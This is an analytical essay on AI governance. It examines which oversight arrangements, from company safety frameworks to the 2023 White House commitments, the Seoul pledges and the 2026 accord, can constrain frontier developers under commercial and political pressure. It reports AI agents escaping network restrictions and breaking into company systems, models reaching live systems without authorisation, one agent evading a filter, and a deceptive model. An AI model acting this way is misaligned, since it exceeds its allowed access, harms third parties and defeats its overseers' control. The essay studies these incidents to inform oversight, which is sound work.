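# Which institutions can constrain powerful AI developers under political and commercial pressure

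## Three designs and the pressures on them

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists dangers that lead legislators to want to constrain such companies: models that evade their developers' control, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, and expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

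Rules against these dangers are easier to write than to enforce. Developers compete for customers and investors, and governments want their own AI industries to lead, so someone will eventually have a reason to get rid of any rule that slows a developer down or costs it money. Whether the rule holds then depends on which institutions can still make the developer comply.

Attempts to constrain frontier developers have taken three forms. One is an internal government check, a body or power inside the state that can examine or restrain developers or the executive itself. Examples include a testing institute, an inspector general, an independent commission, a court or a legislature. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new models.

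Audits and legal duties work by compulsion. In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Illinois will require one every year from 2028 and, according to Capitol News Illinois, is the first state to do so.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires and no authority can enforce as such. Many developers make theirs in a safety framework, a written policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Others make them in a deal with government. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that six AI companies promised President Trump internal controls, audits and board oversight in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

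These forms overlap, so a label like "audit" or "federal oversight" reveals little unless one knows who holds which powers. The accord's signatories promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, which sounds like the legal design, but Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. In Illinois, the state imposes the duty, but the developer picks and pays a private firm to do the checking. Even federal testing of frontier models rests on a voluntary framework, which the White House finalised in August 2026 but did not release, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

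### Strain, questions and verdicts

Commercial strain is pressure from competitors, investors or revenue to loosen or evade a constraint. Political strain is pressure from officeholders, lobbying or elections to weaken, redirect or abolish it. CAISSI, for example, is under political strain. In autumn 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. HeadTopics carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

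Whatever an oversight body is called, four questions matter: who checks the developer, what they can see, what they can stop, and who can remove them or rewrite their rules. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, is a government body that tests frontier models before release. According to Rost's comparison of AI governance regimes, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the Institute's evaluators see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and they cannot block a release that they consider unsafe. Ministers set up the Institute without legislation, so they can redirect it without a vote in Parliament, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months.

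Each arrangement gets one of four verdicts based on its record under strain. It *held* if it bound even when complying meant giving something up. It *weakened* if someone loosened it but it still bound, and it *failed* if it did not bind. It is *untested* if it has not yet faced strain, however strict its text. If a company would have acted the same way without a rule, its compliance is no evidence about whether the rule binds.

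### When a rule survives

Some simple arithmetic helps to locate where strain acts. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of any company's position. Let *G* be the developer's gain from escaping a rule, *p* the chance that someone catches and punishes a breach, *L* the loss that the developer then suffers, and *R* the cost of having the rule rewritten. The rule survives only if

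*G* < *p* × *L*  and  *G* < *R*.

The penalty half comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* applied the standard economic analysis of choice to lawbreaking. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different benefits and costs. If they are indifferent to risk, the deterrent effect depends only on the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected punishment of $100. Becker's theory assumes that offenders take the law as given, so the rewriting cost *R* is an addition to it, and its size is not based on any study.

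Suppose a developer would gain $300 million by skipping a mandatory safety test and lose $500 million if punished for it. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the expected penalty is $100 million, and the developer skips the test. If the chance is 70%, the expected penalty is $350 million, and the developer runs the test, unless it can get the rule rewritten for $20 million. It would then come out $280 million ahead without breaking any law.

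Each kind of pressure affects a different quantity. The table starts with a rule that holds when *G* is $300 million, *p* is 0.7, *L* is $500 million and *R* is $400 million, then changes one number at a time.

| Pressure | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | *G* rises to $380m | The gain exceeds the $350m expected penalty; the developer breaks the rule |
| A weaker inspector | *p* falls to 0.5 | The expected penalty drops to $250m; the developer breaks the rule |
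| Lenient settlements | *L* falls to $400m | The expected penalty drops to $280m; the developer breaks the rule |
| Easy amendment | *R* falls to $20m | The developer has the rule rewritten |

Competition raises *G* because a delay costs more when a rival is about to release. An inspector's *p* depends on its budget and incentives. Stigler observed that societies normally give enforcement agencies much less money than full enforcement would take, and that an agency needs incentives as well as a mandate. If each annual audit has an independent one-in-five chance of exposing a continuing breach, five audits have about a 67 per cent chance of exposing it. But the chances may well not be independent, since an auditor who misses something one year can miss it the next for the same reason.

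Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives real-world figures for part of *L*, with Illinois penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if detection were certain, a $3 million fine would outweigh only gains below $3 million. Any serious deterrence there has to come from the rest of *L*, meaning lost customers, lawsuits and the embarrassment of a bad audit report.

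*R*, the cost of rewriting the rules, varies most between designs. A company can amend its own safety framework for close to nothing. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the White House accord is a single page, and a signatory can leave it without getting a statute repealed. Changing a law takes a campaign that may fail, so *R* must account for the odds. A $10 million campaign with an even chance of success works out to an average of $20 million per successful rewriting.

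The two halves of the condition also interact. If rewriting the rule costs $150 million, a developer who faces a 0.2 chance of punishment does better by breaking the rule (a net $200 million) than by lobbying to change it (a net $150 million). At a 0.7 chance, breaking the rule loses $50 million on average, while lobbying still nets $150 million. In this example, stricter inspection leads the developer to lobby legislators to change the rule instead of breaking it.

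Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a regulator can save money on inspectors by making fines very large, because a lower *p* with a proportionately higher penalty deters just as well. He also noted that a very large *L* may itself lower *p*, because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. Stigler added that if the penalty is severe for every offence, it stops deterring the worst ones. If a developer loses as much for a late report as for a concealed disaster, the penalty gives it no reason to stop at the late report.

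Stop authority is the legal or contractual power to block or halt training, release or use of a system. A fine offsets the developer's gain with a loss, but blocking a release removes the gain itself, so the size of the fine hardly matters. Becker made a similar point about prison, which reduces offences partly because inmates have no opportunity to commit them. But stop authority does not reduce the gain from rewriting the constraint. A developer that stands to gain $300 million from a blocked release would pay almost that much to have the regulator overruled or replaced. Stop authority is therefore fragile without removal protection, a rule that allows an official to be dismissed only for stated causes.

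The arithmetic leaves out a good deal. Some people inside companies would keep a safety promise even if it meant losing money, and an officeholder may attack a check for reasons unrelated to any developer's spending. The arithmetic is useful mainly for asking which of the four quantities a given reform would change.

### Rost's ratings of six regimes

Rost's comparison of regimes ranks voluntary commitments last. He asked one question about each regime on each of six dimensions drawn from political theory. Legitimacy requires public reasons that the people subject to a decision could reasonably accept. Accountability requires information, a forum that can demand explanations, and consequences. Corrigibility means outsiders have the authority to correct or halt the system, and non-domination means the people it affects can contest decisions. Subsidiarity places authority at the lowest level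 that can use it effectively. Resilience means the arrangement degrades gracefully under stress and has no single point of failure.

His ratings, from best to worst, are strong, adequate, strained and failing. He includes the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an analogy, since they do not govern AI.

| Dimension | Sentencing software in US courts | US regulation of AI medical devices | EU AI Act | IAEA safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary laboratory commitments |
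|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
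| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The voluntary column covers the White House commitments of 2023, the pledges companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the companies' own safety frameworks. Rost rated it lowest because the company controls every part of the arrangement. Developers define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. No outside body can make a company justify revising its promises or penalize it for doing so, and people affected by a release have no way to contest it. If a company's internal safety staff leave, nothing takes their place. Rost also wrote that rivals can undercut a developer by spending less on safety, so once one developer lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

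The signatories of the 2026 accord promised outside auditors. Such an auditor would provide some of the missing information but would not impose consequences.

These ratings are one author's judgements. Rost had no second rater, and he says that another analyst could reasonably reach different conclusions on borderline ratings. One such rating is for corrigibility, where he gave voluntary commitments "strained", above the UK Institute's "failing", because developers can and sometimes do hold back their own models. He concedes that a reviewer could argue for "failing". That reviewer is right if the question is whether anyone can restrain a developer against its will, because a developer under pressure may not restrain itself.

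A more basic limit is that Rost assessed how institutions are designed, not how they perform, so a good rating does not prove that a regime would withstand pressure. His sample also cannot show whether weak institutions or powerful technology caused the poor ratings, because the most capable systems in it have the weakest rules. The medical-device regime, which has legal recall powers and decades of experience, got the best rating. That fits the argument for stop authority, but it is only one case.

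### The limits of case evidence

Observing real arrangements under pressure avoids the first of these problems but creates others. There are few cases, and they differ in many ways at once, including the law, the company, the president and the state of the market. Their histories are also short. California's law on frontier developers took effect only in January 2026, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Older industries offer decades of experience, but they are only loosely comparable to AI. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges, whereas, as Rost notes, an AI evaluation can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

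Failures are also easier to see than successes. A broken promise can lead to leaks, hearings and lawsuits, but outsiders can't find evidence of a release that a developer quietly dropped because of a rule. This biases any collection of cases towards pessimism. Undetected breaches bias it towards optimism, and only someone who can see both what the developer considered and what it did could distinguish such a breach from a case where the rule worked.

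## Safety policies that companies write for themselves

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions, which makes it the best case for studying how such a promise changes when rivals are close behind.

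### From capability threshold to decision

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company's existing protections no longer suffice. A model reaches one of these thresholds if it could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For such a model, the company requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which guard against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by criminals and most other attackers.

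Anthropic runs a full assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. In version 2.2 of its policy, that meant a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines processing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements. Testers use versions of the model without safety training, since a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. If they cannot show that the model is safely below the threshold, Anthropic treats it as having crossed it.

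The results go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether to release the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with some power over the board's membership.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy leaves the same two people in charge. They also propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. No outsider has to agree to the changes, though the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

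The 2026 versions add some checks. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its own account of the dangers its models pose, and at least 200 employees see it without redactions. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The Trust can also order an outside review and must approve the reviewer. Otherwise, outside review is required only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Reviewers may publish objections but cannot block anything.

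These policies depend heavily on how the company interprets ambiguous test results. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, another of its thresholds. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In biology, Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

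A company in that position has a motive to resolve the doubt in its own favour. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, as saying that the old policy created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure, but outsiders have little means of checking that, because the people who felt the pressure also ran the tests.

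### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

In the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that competitors' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

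Williams and Freund trace the exceptions through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

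Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic divided its safeguards into plans it expects to carry out whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers, which the old policy had required at higher capability levels, became a recommendation. The ASL-3 protections already in place remained a unilateral commitment.

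Anthropic gave three reasons: the thresholds had turned out too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the federal government had turned against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build without government help. Its underlying argument was that if a careful developer paused while careless ones went on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

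The critics objected mostly to the way Anthropic had presented the old promise. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always said that it might do so if others did not adopt similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself. One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think the company broke its commitments, and that some of them no longer trust any lab's safety promises.

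Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revision, but Anthropic did not use the exception it had written. The 2024 clause required a rival to have passed a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic names no such rival in version 3.0. It rewrote the rule in anticipation of a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, and it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

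Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think an honest account of its limits is better than a promise it would not keep. The Risk Reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally, which no other developer reports on in such a structured way. Still, Williams and Freund list easy promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. Competition alone does not seem to explain why those are missing.

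### Other companies' exits and disputes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI may therefore lower a high standard after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic has, since February 2026, set a lower standard and promised to raise it if its rivals raise theirs. Outsiders can see when a rival releases a system, but OpenAI alone decides whether that rival's safeguards are "comparable".

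Such wording has already caused disputes. Gallagher describes one for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Critics said this rating required safeguards in case the model itself acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts found no ambiguity. Nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

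In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to models designed for coding.

### Why one company finds it hard to pause alone

Anthropic's argument about competition has a standard form in game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause until their safeguards are ready. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each company.

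| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So A does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if they paused together. A company that keeps a pledge to pause alone gets 0, while its rival gets 4.

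If A promises to pause only if B does, and keeps its word, B can no longer get the 4 for continuing alone, because A will continue whenever B does. B must choose between 3 for pausing together and 1 for continuing together, so it pauses. But A could then raise its own payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking its promise once B has stopped. A joint pledge with a penalty removes that incentive. If any company that continues loses 2, continuing alone yields 2 instead of 4, and continuing together yields −1 instead of 1, so each company does better by pausing whatever the other does. However, somebody has to detect the breach and collect the penalty, and a company's own framework provides nobody to do it.

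All this assumes that a company would rather race ahead of a paused rival than pause alongside it. Executives who believe their own warnings may not want that. If the 4 in the table were a 2, each company would prefer to pause if the other did, and A would do better by pausing if it thought B was more than 50% likely to pause. The companies might then need only an inspector they both trust, rather than an enforcer to penalize racing.

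Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy makes conditional promises about models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match them, delaying if necessary.

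The second promise is weaker than it looks because it depends on all the competitors giving strong evidence of safety. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is about 41%. A single holdout justifies the others in continuing, and that holdout may be the least careful company in the industry.

The table also leaves out everyone outside the two companies. Williams and Freund note that a pause by one developer would have credibly signaled that it took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable while justifying release would not have the same effect. The benefit of signaling through a pause goes mainly to the public, which is a reason to expect companies to do it too rarely.

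### The pauses of 2026

Companies nevertheless did stop work in 2026, at some cost, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established.

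Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, *Fortune* reported. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It published its investigation on 26 August. Outside investigators were thus able to examine non-public evidence and publish their findings, but after the damage had occurred.

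After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. As far as its published account shows, Anthropic had not been looking for such incidents before the disclosure.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent evaded a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and then, as the Press Trust of India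 reported, announced that it was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

These pauses followed failures, and a company whose agents have just broken into another firm's systems has legal and reputational reasons to stop even if it never wrote a safety framework. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence about safety frameworks than their cost suggests.

A threshold in OpenAI's safety framework seems to have delayed its model Astra and narrowed access to it. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "critical" capability, the framework's top level, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the critical rating in cybersecurity on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, reserving the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

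Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. Reuters reported the decision, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. This is the best example on record of a frontier developer giving up a planned product before the public could use it.

In each case the developer decided for itself whether to pause. OpenAI also chose when to resume, promising to do so once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Its control over disclosure matters just as much, because an outside body cannot react to an incident it does not know about, even if the company eventually pauses. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and that the company had disclosed this only hours before it announced the latest pause.

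### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

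Embedded evaluators could ease the confidence problem in the two-company game by telling A and B whether the other has really paused, which neither can learn from public statements. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recall, even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Permanent access would also make warnings such as the traffic of May 2026 harder to overlook, provided that evaluators are allowed to see security logs as well as finished models.

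Access lets outsiders see a laboratory's work, but at most laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, they can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The pledges do not change that. Rosenbacke and colleagues would like contracts to give outsiders the power to stop work, and eventually a law to make that power binding. Until then, a company that dislikes what its evaluators find risks embarrassment, and it can end the arrangement by choice, just as it began it. Amodei himself sees a limit to pacing, because democracies feel they must keep a lead over China.

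### Boards, trusts and shareholders

A developer's own board might be able to stop it even if no outsider can. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that then controlled the company, and it owed no duty to investors. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was not about a safety threshold, so it is weak evidence of how a board would handle one. It does show that a legal power to remove the chief executive is of little use if employees and investors can ruin the company in response.

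In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. The reorganisation first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under terms published by Delaware's attorney general, a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. Because a state official has an interest in preserving this power, it should be harder to remove than a clause in the Preparedness Framework. However, the committee's members are OpenAI directors, and they would face the same pressure from staff and investors as the board did in 2023.

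Anthropic's counterpart is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust gained its power over outside reviews in April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. The board only has to consult the Trust on amendments to the policy, so the trustees could not have vetoed version 3.0 directly. They influence the policy through the directors they appoint.

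Investors' claims on Anthropic are growing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that the company had submitted draft papers for a stock-market listing, days after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that it had also signed agreements over eleven months for computing power worth up to $517 billion. Such obligations make every month without a new product expensive. A listing could also discourage false claims about safety practices, since securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, and such claims could become expensive. But that law would not stop the board from adopting a weaker safety policy and describing it accurately.

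The verdict on company safety frameworks is *weakened*. Anthropic built and kept its ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI's critical threshold slowed a release in August 2026. But Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, the commitment that would have set it back the most, before any model would have required a pause.

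## Promises to the White House, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have brokered three rounds of joint promises from AI companies. Joint promises should protect a careful company from the disadvantage of holding back alone, but none of these provided for inspections or penalties.

### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden's White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models,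 study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". If that meant the frontier at the time of each release, the promise would never apply to a company that stayed just behind the leader. The September text closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

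The White House set up no way to monitor compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

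The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better.

Securing model weights got the lowest score, which the paper gives as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The figures differ because the paper scores Palantir, a data-analytics company, inconsistently. The detailed score table gives Palantir all three available points, for a total of 11 out of 48, or 22.9%. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, for a total of 8 out of 48, or 17%. Removing Palantir's three points would hardly affect the other results; the September group's average would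 be 43.3%.

The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because eight of the 16 companies made no such models and received full marks anyway. Excluding those questions for those eight companies lowers the share of points awarded across the whole study from 53% to 50%.

All these figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well but have good security reasons not to say how, and model reports were the only thing the signatories had promised to publish. The 34% score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because a company that wants such reports has good reason to advertise the reward.

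Some points are also weak evidence that the promises had an effect. All 16 companies earned a point for describing their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. All 16 also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making any future commitments publish a progress report after six months, partly to show whether the promise had changed what they did.

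### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already made promises to the White House. The others included Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, so some competitors outside the United States took on the same obligations. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

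The deadline had an effect. Wildeford wrote from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all launched frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs. The promise is the most likely reason five companies published the same kind of document around the same date, and that timing is better evidence of influence than anything in the 2023 scores. However, a framework is easy to publish. xAI produced only a draft, promised a revised version within three months, missed that date and published it in August 2025.

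Reports on individual models caused more trouble. The White House signatories had promised to publish safety evaluations with significant new releases, and the Seoul signatories had promised openness about how they applied their frameworks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model's first safety document, a short model card, about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish its model card until August. The companies decided which releases counted as "experimental" or "frontier", and no authority could overrule them.

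The Seoul promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for competition, so Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral pause pledge is hard to reconcile with it. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic did so. But because companies can revise the promise this way, it gives their rivals little assurance.

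### The accord of September 2026

President Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the 2023 commitments. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made new promises to Trump by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

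The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the short text, which has four layers. The first is internal controls, under which each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

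With such a chain in place, OpenAI might have understood its agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 sooner, because a team whose only job was to test its detection systems would have had reason to pursue it. An auditor who reports to directors can also raise a problem that executives would rather leave alone.

But the signatories agreed on no standard for the auditor to apply. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring catches 60% of its models' attempts to leave a test environment, the accord would provide no basis for deciding whether the company had passed. The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies under audit will write the criteria. The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors and has no penalties. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them or send them to the government.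 In this respect it is weaker than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports and information sharing with governments.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Each company, against its own framework | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee |
| What they can see | Whatever companies publish | Internally, everything; outsiders see what companies publish | Internal controls, to an extent that each company decides |
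| What they can stop | Nothing | Each company promises to stop itself | No stated power to halt training or release |
| Who can rewrite the rules | Each company, for itself | Each company, for its own framework | The signatories; any of them can leave |

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The signatories said the controls were critical to a safe future whether or not any law requires them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, Kumari reports, "almost like a constitution". He wants companies to police themselves and argues that the United States must keep its lead over China. On that view, a voluntary accord adds safeguards without slowing the companies down.

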